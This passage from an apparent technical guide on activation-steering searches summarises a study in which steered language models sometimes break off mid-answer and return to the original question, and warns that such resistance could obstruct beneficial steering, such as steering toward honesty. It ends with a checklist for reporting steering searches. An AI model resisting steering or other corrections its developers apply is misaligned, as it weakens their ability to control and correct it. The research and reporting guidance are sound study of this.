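A search may also fall short because the model recovers from the intervention partway through its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward unrelated ones. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question, even though the steering was still active.

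The largest model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 learned features they had linked to self-correction, restarts fell by a quarter. Switching off random features had no such effect.

Resistance at this rate would lower a configuration's average only slightly, so it can't explain a search in which every configuration failed. But the measure counts only explicit restarts, and the model may also recover without one. It is unclear whether models resist a push toward honesty as they do one toward an irrelevant topic. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could obstruct beneficial steering as well as attacks.

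Recovery was most common at steering coefficients slightly below the one the researchers set for their main test, and at higher coefficients the text became repetitive. An engineer who sees restarts should score whole responses, because the first 64 tokens may show the steered behaviour while the rest does not.

### What a search report should contain

- The full list of sites, vectors and coefficients, with the rule for any shortlist and the layers it left out.
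- The utility formula, quality floor, threshold and judge, all fixed before the search.
- The number of pulls, how the search divided them, when it stopped, and how many earlier searches the engineer abandoned.
- The chosen configuration's score on held-out prompts, with an interval and the number of prompts.
- Scores on the same prompts for the unsteered model, the best plain instruction and the control vectors.
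- Results on written answers and reworded prompts.
- The change in each other safety behaviour, listed separately, including tests on hostile inputs.
- After a failed search, which of the three claims the evidence supports, and how much of the space could still contain a working configuration.
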